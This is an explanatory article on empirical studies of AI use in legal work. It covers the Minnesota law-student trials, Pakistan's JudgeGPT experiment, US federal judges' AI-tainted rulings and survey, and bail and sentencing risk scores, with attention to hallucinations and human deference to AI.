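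Accuracy improved much less. Students using Vincent AI scored lower for accuracy on one assignment, and students using o1-preview scored higher when they analysed a single document that the researchers supplied. Better prose can make the remaining errors harder for a supervising partner to notice.

The graders found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, 3 in work done with Vincent AI and 4 in work done without AI. These counts exclude hallucinations that students noticed and deleted, so they can't be used to calculate the share that students caught. If every student finished, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, so at most about 4% of those written with o1-preview contained a hallucination. The difference between o1-preview and no AI could be due to chance. If hallucinations were equally likely in both conditions and occurred independently, a split at least as uneven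 as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time.

The students in this trial were worse at judging how AI had helped them. They thought o1-preview had done more for their speed and Vincent AI more for their quality, but the researchers measured something closer to the reverse. This error is a reason for caution about the suggestion in the ABA's Opinion 512 that a lawyer's own experience with a legal tool can justify checking its work less.

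### Four stages with Gemini 2.5 Pro

The third trial addressed a longer-term worry about validators, that lawyers who let AI read for them may not understand the material well enough to notice errors later. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students took part in autumn 2025, in a session of about three hours with financial rewards for good work. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that students who used AI at the start would do worse once they could no longer use it.

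In Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper describes the four stages.

| Stage | Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Comprehension | Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
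| Application | Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revision | Improve that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

The researchers wanted an unfamiliar subject and chose servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that still apply to goods after they change hands. In the first stage, the early-AI group uploaded the sources and asked Gemini for a synthesis. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the researchers then told these students to read the sources, check Gemini's output against them and ask follow-up questions. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the group's memos were 50% to 70% better than the control group's and took less time.

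In the second stage, students answered six questions without the sources or their memos, and the early-AI group showed no loss of comprehension. A test this short could have missed a small loss, but the result does not support the fear that students had learned nothing from writing a memo with Gemini's help.

In the third stage, the students worked without AI to identify the strengths and weaknesses of a client's position, recommend arguments and answer the other side's. The early-AI group did better than the control group, contrary to the prediction. This advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that they carried this understanding into the next task.

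The early-AI group may also have done better because they had better notes, since students could consult their own first memo during the third stage. Controlling for the quality of the memo would remove the advantage in either case, so it cannot show whether these students understood the law better or just had a better text to work from. The closed-book test separates the two explanations better, and on that test the researchers reported no harm, but they did not report an improvement. The trial is therefore good evidence that early AI use did no short-term damage under these conditions, and weaker evidence that the students understood the law better.

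The difference would matter at a hearing, where a lawyer answering a judge's unexpected question has to rely mostly on memory. A lawyer writing advice can keep the AI-assisted memo open. Schwarcz thinks AI could also make junior lawyers better at oral argument. The closed-book result is compatible with that but doesn't establish it.

### Whether the time limit handicapped the control group

A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources and write a memo. On this view, the trial showed only that reading with AI's help works better than reading in a hurry.

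Schwarcz replied that the packet was 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, and that the memo needed only about 750 words. His team had tested the time limit beforehand and found it adequate. The control group used 69.46 minutes on average. He added that the researchers had expected the control group to do better later, so they had good reason to give it enough time to read.

At 200 words a minute, reading the packet once takes 25 minutes and leaves 50 for the memo. That is enough for a diligent student to finish, but not to reread much of a difficult subject. The average time of 69.46 minutes is less reassuring than Schwarcz suggests. If a quarter of the students finished 20 minutes early, the rest had less than a minute left on average. The early-AI group was under less pressure, averaging about 61 minutes, a figure the critic gave and Schwarcz did not dispute. Schwarcz told the critic that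 the researchers had no way of knowing how the students had divided their time between reading and writing, so it is also unknown how thoroughly the early-AI group read the sources it was supposed to check.

Schwarcz said the researchers meant time to matter, because lawyers work to deadlines. That answers the objection for lawyers in a hurry, who seem to do at least as well later if they start with AI. It doesn't settle whether AI-assisted reading is as good as unhurried reading. A control group with two hours might have matched or beaten the early-AI group in the third stage. Repeating the trial with a longer time limit would test this.

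### Strong drafts that got worse

In the final stage, all the students spent up to 20 minutes revising their application memos with Gemini. Weaker memos improved, but many of the stronger ones got slightly worse. The researchers had expected everyone to benefit.

Schwarcz offers an explanation that he calls speculation. The students were tired and short of time, and an AI can reword a careful passage in ways that make it vaguer or change its meaning. Writers can easily miss such changes because they already know what they meant. For instance, a student might write that a court may enforce a restriction if the buyer knew about it, and Gemini might shorten the sentence and change "may" to "will". Reading quickly, the student would still see the original point, and so would over-rely on the AI despite knowing the text best.

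The design does not rule out other explanations. Everyone used Gemini in this stage, so no group revised by hand, and 20 minutes of tired editing might have made some good memos worse even without AI. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again, could also explain part of the pattern. If two gradings of the same unchanged memos had a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread, memos that scored 10 points above average the first time would average only 8 points above it the second time. Weak memos would appear to improve for the same reason.

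In the podcast, Schwarcz recalled that GPT-4 had hurt some of the stronger students in his earlier research, while the 2024 tools helped both strong and weak students. He therefore doubts that model quality alone explains the decline in the third trial, and suspects that revision carries a particular risk. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that he advises limiting AI use when tired or facing a tight deadline. Lawyers probably most want AI at those times, and Sullivan & Cromwell's fabricated citations were in an emergency motion. Marking every change between the two versions would at least draw the writer's attention to the changes, although a writer with only minutes left might accept them all.

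### Reading with AI and reading only the summary

Other experiments suggest that the effect on reasoning depends on whether people still read the source. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave undergraduate criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real judgment or an AI-generated summary of it. Students who had only the summary could not answer questions about the case correctly or fully, because the summary left out too much. Bednar's students had the sources and were told to read them, so the two results are compatible.

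Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested two kinds of AI help with 206 law students reviewing legal complaints. AI highlighting cut review time by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary changed neither speed nor quality, and students given both were slower than those given highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, but the finding is plausible because highlighting directs attention within the original document, where the reader can still see the surrounding text. Highlighting could also lead a reader to skip an important passage that the software had not marked, so the result depends on how well the software selects passages.

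None of these experiments shows how years of AI use affect lawyers. Schwarcz considers this long-term effect the biggest risk. He still bans AI for his first-year students because he thinks they need to learn to question an argument before they can question an AI's, though he admits he has no data for this. A similar question arises about consultants' skills, and a three-hour session can't answer it for either profession.

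The trials also made good judgment easier than it is in practice. In the third trial, the researchers chose the sources, split the job into narrow steps and told students how to check the AI's work. Schwarcz thinks the narrow steps may help explain why the students did well. An associate usually has to find the relevant cases, and may not know that one is missing. The students also knew that someone would grade their work, whereas an associate may expect a partner to skim theirs.

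Schwarcz thinks upper-level students are reasonable stand-ins for first- and second-year associates. He has not had the money to test experienced lawyers. He expects they would get more from AI because they spend much of their time judging other people's work. That seems likely, but experience helps only when lawyers apply it. Steven Howe, for example, had practised for 40 years when he filed the brief in *Farris*.

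### Drafting and editing contracts

The evidence on contracts differs from the evidence on litigation documents, and the two contract-drafting tasks had different results. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 improved both quality and speed more on the house-painting contract than on any of the other three tasks. In the 2024 trial, neither of two newer tools clearly improved the nondisclosure agreement. The researchers had supplied the painting contract's main terms and asked for at most two pages of plain English, so students mostly had to turn a list into clear prose, which GPT-4 did well. Each trial included only one contract, so the difference could come from the assignment, the grading or the tools, and neither result shows whether AI is good or bad at contracts in general.

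Lawyers reviewing a contract often have to redline it, which means marking proposed changes for the other side. In early 2025, the *Vals Legal AI Report* compared four legal AI tools with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks, including redlining. According to Vals AI's page on Vincent AI, one of the tools, it scored 53.6% at redlining and the lawyers scored 79.7%, although it beat them at summarising documents, by 58.9% to 50.3%. At the time, lawyers had a good deal to add to that tool's edits. The margin may be smaller now, since the test is almost two years old.

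Vals AI scored the lawyers and the tools separately, so its figures don't show which of Vincent AI's edits a lawyer would have accepted. Logs from everyday contract software would record which edits lawyers accepted, but not whether those edits were sound. A lawyer may reject a sound edit because the client has already conceded the point or wants to close the deal by Friday.

### When the professor's answer is worse than the AI's

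Correcting an AI's work improves it only if the lawyer's version is better. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a study run from Stanford, compared answers written by law professors with answers written by AI. Sixteen professors of contract law at 14 US law schools wrote short answers to questions that students might ask after class. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that could consult the course textbook, answered the same questions. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

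On average, the 16 professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. Each chose AI answers more often than not, and the preference was about as strong for hypothetical cases as for questions about settled rules. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of the preference. The professors judged the answers in August 2025. The researchers later used another AI model to judge newer systems, which it also ranked above the professors.

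The comparison put the professors at a disadvantage because they aimed to write each answer in about three minutes, without research. Nobody edited the AI's answers, so the study did not test human correction, but its results show how correction could increase the number of harmful answers. Suppose a professor reviews 1,000 AI answers, of which about 35 are harmful. The professor catches half of those, needlessly replaces 10% of the good ones, and writes replacements that are harmful at the professors' average rate of 12.1%. The number of harmful answers falls only to about 31. If the professor needlessly replaces 15% of the good answers, it rises to about 37. A professor who made small edits and had time to look things up would probably do better.

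The professors still preferred the human answer in about a quarter of the comparisons, so a reviewer who could recognise those cases would improve on the AI alone. Expertise didn't obviously help with this, since professors whose own answers were popular with colleagues were no more likely than others to favour a human answer. When two or more professors compared the same pair of answers to a hypothetical case, one by Gemini and one by a professor, they agreed only about 65% of the time. A change that one expert considers a correction may therefore look like a false override to another.

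In a test of legal research products later that year, Vals AI (2025) found that lawyers outperformed the AI on four of ten types of question. Lawyers did better when an answer required a deeper understanding of context, a comparison of several jurisdictions or a synthesis that called for judgment. On the individual questions where lawyers scored higher, they led by an average of nine percentage points.

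## Judges using AI to research and draft rulings

A judge's order binds the parties once it takes effect, whereas a lawyer's faulty brief has no legal force unless a judge relies on it. The people best placed to catch a judge's mistake are often the judge's own clerks, or lawyers who have to appear before that judge again.

The largest experiment on judges using generative AI took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with the judiciary to build a chatbot, JudgeGPT, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups.

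| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

Comparing the general-training group with the control group shows the effect of access to the tool, and comparing the two groups with access shows the effect of learning how to use it.

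JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which newer models have since surpassed. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A keyword search picked ten passages from about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for the model to use, and its answer had footnotes that judges could open to read the source. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. The instructors repeatedly told judges to check the output against the sources.

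After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had averaged nearly 60 logins and more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with general training. Some of the difference came from assignments in the targeted course that required AI, but the gap kept widening after the course ended. Use eventually fell, and only 234 of 1,531 registered users logged in during May 2026.

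The groups are harder to compare than the table suggests because they did not all start in the same year. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and the researchers randomly chose 487 to start at once and 492 to wait until September. The general-training and control groups started in 2025, so it seems that only the 580 judges in that year's intake could have been assigned to any of the three groups. Within that intake, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they used AI frequently by about 8 percentage points over the control group, and general training raised it by about 7, but neither effect was statistically significant.

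### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated each district's exposure, which is the number of its judges assigned to JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024 divided by the number working there in 2023. They then tested whether districts with more exposure resolved more cases in 2024, relative to their own record since 2021. In simplified form, their equation is

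cases resolved = β × exposure × (1 in 2024, otherwise 0) + district effect + year effect + controls

The district effect absorbs lasting differences, such as size, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all districts. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. The researchers estimated β at 9,239, which is the predicted increase in a district's yearly total if exposure rose from zero to 100%. Exposure in the median district was about 20%, so the predicted increase there is

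9,239 × 0.20 ≈ 1,848 cases a year

or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. The figure is for one district, not the whole country.

Which volunteers got JudgeGPT first was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not, so a district with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. The researchers found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts before the trial, and the estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out. However, they did not control for the number of volunteers, which would have helped to isolate the random part of exposure. They also had only one year of data after the start, an unusual one in which the national total of resolved cases rose from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million. The exposure measure also leaves out another 492 judges who gained access that September.

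The effect is also surprisingly large. The average district has about 20 judges, so β implies that each judge with JudgeGPT resolved about 462 more cases a year, an increase of roughly a third. Those judges each sent a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, so this is about two extra cases per prompt. Judges could have reused the chatbot's text as a template in many similar cases, but that is still a lot to expect from such light use.

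Exposure is a share and can't exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics also give it a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, with no explanation. This may be a mistake only in the summary, but if such values entered the main calculation, a few districts could have dominated the result. An alternative calculation, using the logarithm of the number of judges with JudgeGPT, also found an increase, but with the full set of controls it was significant only at the 10% level.

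The court data end in December 2024, before the general-training group started in February 2025, so they cannot show whether training affected output. The estimate of 1,848 cases combines the effects of access and targeted training.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Mehmood and colleagues found no increase in appeals that would suggest the faster rulings were more often wrong. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and at 20% exposure the estimated change was a fall of about 0.17 per 1,000, or less than 1%. These were appeals to other judges within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of quality, but they take years to appear. A litigant may also fail to recognise an AI error or be unable to afford an appeal, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the rulings were right.

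The researchers collected about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted as coursework. The judges may have submitted some of their better work, and the main comparisons cover only 191 to 259 judges. Software from Pangram Labs classified about 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher with targeted training and 28 points higher with general training, but both estimates were imprecise, and a joint test could not rule out that neither type of training had an effect.

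Judges in the control group could use other AI tools, as the group's 15% indicates. In the follow-up survey, 55% of them said they used generative AI frequently. The trial therefore compared JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using, not with work done entirely by hand.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that each judge wrote before and after the course. It preferred the later judgment in 42% of comparisons for the control group and about 59% for the targeted-training group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared 90 pairs agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time. A language model might favour prose that another language model has polished, so these results are modest evidence of better judgments.

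Judgments did not become significantly longer or harder to read. With targeted training, the estimated number of references to statutes and precedents fell by about three from a control average of 7.4, but the margin of error included both no change and a very large drop. None of the measures tested whether the cited authorities existed or supported the judge's point. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may lower quality, but the estimate for the general-training group is positive and too imprecise to show whether quality rose or fell.

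### What judges asked JudgeGPT

Mehmood and colleagues used an AI model to classify the conversations of 805 judges. The table gives each task's average share of a judge's conversations.

| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| Open legal questions | 40% |
| Improving the judge's own text | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 12% |
| Advice on how to rule in a particular case | 8% |
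| Summarising or answering questions about a supplied document | 4% |

One open question was whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a new suit in a family court. A judge described two brothers' dispute over a business that one said their late father had owned, and asked how the case should be decided.

The model also classified the role that judges gave the chatbot. On average, a judge sought general information in 55% of conversations and, in 17%, asked JudgeGPT to carry out a decision the judge had already made, such as drafting an acquittal. In another 18%, the judge handed over work that courts expect judges to do themselves, asking JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. The researchers call this substantive delegation.

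Compared with general training, targeted training increased the share of chatbot conversations about improving text and summarising documents, which the instructors had recommended as valuable and low-risk uses. It reduced the share about open legal questions, those not tied to a particular law or precedent, where the instructors had warned that chatbots are especially likely to hallucinate.

The advice makes sense because some uses of AI take much longer to check than others. A judge who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph's grammar can compare the new version with the original in a minute. To check an answer about the time limit for an appeal, the judge has to find the statute, make sure it is current and look for later decisions that interpret it, which is most of the research the chatbot was supposed to save. JudgeGPT's footnotes help when the search has found the right passage, but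 they won't include a relevant case that the search missed.

Editing has risks too, as the last stage of the Minnesota trial suggested. A changed verb in a court order can alter what someone has to do. Most judges with access had taken the targeted course, but open questions were still the most common use.

The study did not measure whether judges accepted wrong answers. The researchers gave the model that classified the conversations only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies. They report neither how often those replies were wrong nor how often judges opened the footnotes, so the detection rate and the false override rate are unknown. The delegation figure is also uncertain, because a judge who asks how to rule may already have decided and want a second opinion. Since the platform stored the conversations, lawyers could grade a sample of the replies and check whether any errors appeared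 in the same judges' rulings.

### Two American rulings with AI errors

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Both later acknowledged, in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, that staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. The business news site PYMNTS reported this without naming the judges.

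Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. According to his letter, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone, against his chambers' policy.

Judge Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements attributed to people who had given none in the case. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by compiling public information from the case file.

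Both judges said that their chambers normally reviewed drafts and checked citations, but that these drafts were put on the docket, the court's official record, before that review. They gave little detail about how this could happen. If their accounts are right, the rulings show that a court can issue a ruling in a judge's name without the review that everyone assumes it has had. They are not evidence that a judge read an AI's errors and believed them.

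Neals replaced his spoken ban on using generative AI for research and drafting with a written one. This removes any doubt about the rule but does not detect breaches, and Sullivan & Cromwell's written policy did not prevent its errors the following year. Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him, and told staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases. His remedy is stronger because staff have to find each case, which they can't do if it doesn't exist. But printed cases would not have revealed the nonexistent witness statements in his order. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the evidence.

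The American staff used general-purpose tools, one of them secretly, whereas Pakistan's judges had an authorised tool with a library of local law and, in most cases, training. Pakistan's approach may well have been safer. However, the American errors came to light because lawyers in two prominent cases read the rulings closely, and nobody has reported a comparable check of the Pakistani judgments.

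### What federal judges say they do

The two incidents don't show how common AI is in judges' chambers. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges they had identified, and 112 (22%) replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports that about 62% of those who replied had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey for their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research service was the most common tool, used by 38%, followed by ChatGPT at 29%.

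Judges mainly used AI to find and read material, not to write or decide.

| Use of AI in the judge's own work | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures represent two judges each. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be as high as about 6%, and the judges who didn't reply may differ from those who did. The survey also went out less than two months after the letters from Neals and Wingate became public, when judges might have been reluctant to admit drafting with AI. Fifteen judges gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used one of the listed tools but also that they did not use AI in their work.

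Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (40%) than by themselves, and some said they did not know whether their staff used AI. A third permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Neals's chambers had a ban, so they would have ranked among the most cautious in a survey of policies.

Several judges described errors they had seen or heard about. One judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A third worried that, when editing other people's work, they might miss a nuance they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and thought AI would multiply that risk. A judge with thousands of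 open cases admitted being unlikely to notice fabricated citations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out.

### Deciding before drafting

Many judges who allow AI let it help with research but not decide cases. One told Jaitley and colleagues, "we make the decision. We write the opinions." Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, also decides the case himself, but he then uses AI to help draft the ruling.

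If a judge decides before reading an AI draft, the draft cannot anchor the decision. A judge who starts from a persuasive draft may never seriously consider the other side. The same concern arises when a judge sees a statistical risk score before deciding on bail. A judge who has already decided can also compare the draft with that decision, and will probably notice if the draft reaches the wrong result.

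Deciding a case before seeing an AI draft only partly protects a judge's judgment if AI has already shaped what the judge knows. Some judges in the survey use AI to summarise long documents and build timelines. If a summary leaves out testimony that would have changed the result, the judge can decide before seeing any draft and still rely on the AI's selection of evidence. Deciding first works best when the judge has also read the main briefs and evidence.

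A more serious objection is that writing is part of deciding. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they could not justify their conclusion on paper and had to change it. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any result, so a judge who hands over the drafting may not notice that a conclusion is unjustified. A judge who has committed to an outcome may also be less suspicious of an invented precedent that supports it.

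A ruling's reasons matter even when the outcome is right, because the losing party needs them to appeal and other courts may follow them. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the Mississippi law. Even if he had decided on that result before the clerk opened Perplexity, the original order could have contained the same false statements.

One judge in the survey suggested asking AI for other possible legal conclusions after chambers had reached its own. Chambers would still get the benefit of deciding first, and the alternatives might replace some of the testing that reasoning gets when a judge writes the ruling. This use seems uncommon. In Pakistan, critiques of legal arguments made up only about 1.5% of a judge's conversations with AI on average.

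Experiments in other fields have tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly if they answer before seeing its output, but they don't settle what judges lose by not writing. A direct test would give judges realistic case files and randomly assign them to one of three procedures:

- Decide, then write the opinion by hand.
- Decide, then edit an AI draft that supports the decision.
- Read an AI draft before deciding.

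The researchers would plant errors in the AI drafts, including real cases that don't support the point they're cited for, and record each judge's view before and after the writing. Comparing the two procedures that use AI would show whether deciding first reduces anchoring and whether it changes the share of planted errors that judges catch. Comparing the two that begin with a decision would show how often writing by hand changes a judge's mind. Independent experts would need to assess whether those changes were improvements. The cases should preferably involve fairly clear law, since the two lawyers in Pakistan disagreed about more than a quarter of the pairs on which both had a preference.

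If judges changed their minds in 5% of cases when writing by hand and 2% when editing an AI draft, such a trial would need nearly 600 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single American court could not supply that many, but Pakistan's judiciary has already enrolled more than 1,500 judges in one experiment.

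## Who decides when a judge or lender is given a risk score

American courts gave judges risk scores long before ChatGPT existed. A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to do something, such as miss a court date or default on a loan. Most scores in criminal courts come from simple statistical formulas, although researchers often describe them as AI. The scores are useful for studying deference because court records contain both the recommendation and the judge's decision, often for thousands of people.

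### How a bail score is built

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and whether to require money as security. One of the best-known tools for this decision is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Its designers needed records of what earlier defendants did after release. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, they then appear to have used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, and rounded the results to whole points.

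The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and criminal history but not race or gender. Points for these factors give one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula combines the scores and flag with local policy and resources to produce a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

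The second formula requires someone to choose how much risk is too much. Data can show that defendants in a group have a 20% chance of missing court, but not whether that risk justifies asking them for money they may not have. County officials make this choice before the judge sees the case, so they make part of the decision.

The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, which is clearly better than guessing but leaves many errors for a judge to correct.

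### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. The legislature wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk to probation or a shorter term. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is below a cutoff, the cover page has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges have to turn to later pages for the score itself, and those pages don't give a probability of reoffending. In a survey cited in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool.

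Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response to the risk score but often departed from its recommendations. Their 2019 working paper compared defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative punishment with similar defendants who scored just above the cutoff. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

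To find the overall effect, the researchers used the change among defendants who were not eligible for a score as a guide to what would have happened without it:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

Their *Online Appendix* (2023) covers about 64,600 defendants sentenced between mid-2000 and mid-2004. After controlling for other differences, the estimated effect was an increase of 1.0 percentage point in the chance of incarceration and 0.8 points in the chance of a new felony conviction within three years. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, so there was no evidence that the state had reduced imprisonment or crime.

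One reason is that the score was weak, with an AUC of only 0.579. The researchers' own model, which used a more advanced method and more information, reached just 0.591, so better software would hardly have helped with these records. It is also harder to rank people by risk when they have all committed similar offences.

The other reason is that judges had aims the score left out. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. After adjusting for differences between judges, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The working paper estimates that the score raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's, and that the increase would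 have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Following them all would also have reduced incarceration overall, so by overruling the score judges gave up some of the benefit the legislature wanted.

Prosecutors made some of the departures attributed here to judges. About 88% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor and the defence often agree on a sentence for the judge to approve. Both sides can see the worksheet while they negotiate.

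### What a detained defendant would have done

A judge's decision to detain someone is harder to check than a lawyer's citation, because nobody can look up what the defendant would have done if released. A judge who overrules a recommendation to release someone may have prevented a robbery or detained a harmless person for months, and the court record is the same in both cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

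Judges may detain people for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score makes the judges' decisions look worse than they were.

A better method uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 9 of those released commit a crime. A lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 16 of those released do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, then 7 of the extra 20 people offended, so about 35% of the people whom only the strict judge detains would have offended if released. Researchers still have to make assumptions about the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detains, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

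Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), used random assignment to study bail judges who overruled an algorithm. Their data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to the NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

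The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working paper of the same title. That is only about six of the 62 judges in the sample. To find out what distinguished them, Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case files that the algorithm did not use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would misbehave. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seem to have known which of it was useful.

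### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA by providing it at a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judicial officers called commissioners chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The counts below come from the tables in the paper's 2024 preprint.

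| How often the commissioner departed from the recommendation | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Showing commissioners the PSA's recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about 6 percentage points, from 70% to about 76%. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 76% figure overstates how much they deferred to the recommendation. Few workplaces could make this comparison, because few ever withhold an AI's output at random.

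The trial also offers a neat way around the unobserved outcomes. Let b be the share of people given cash bail, m the share given a signature bond who then commit a crime, and p the share who would commit one if everyone received a signature bond. There are two kinds of wrong decision. The first is a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend, which is m. The second is cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Of the people given bail, a share p − m of all cases would have offended, so the second kind of error is b − (p − m). The total error rate is

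m + b − (p − m) = b + 2m − p

Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The difference is the change in b plus twice the change in m, both of which the court can observe. The use of cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it. The recommendation changed who received cash bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the total error rate.

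The researchers also asked what would have happened if commissioners had followed every recommendation. The trial had no such group, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but the formula would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail. When the outcome measured was new crime, the commissioners' own decisions were better if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer models have long since overtaken, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the same information.

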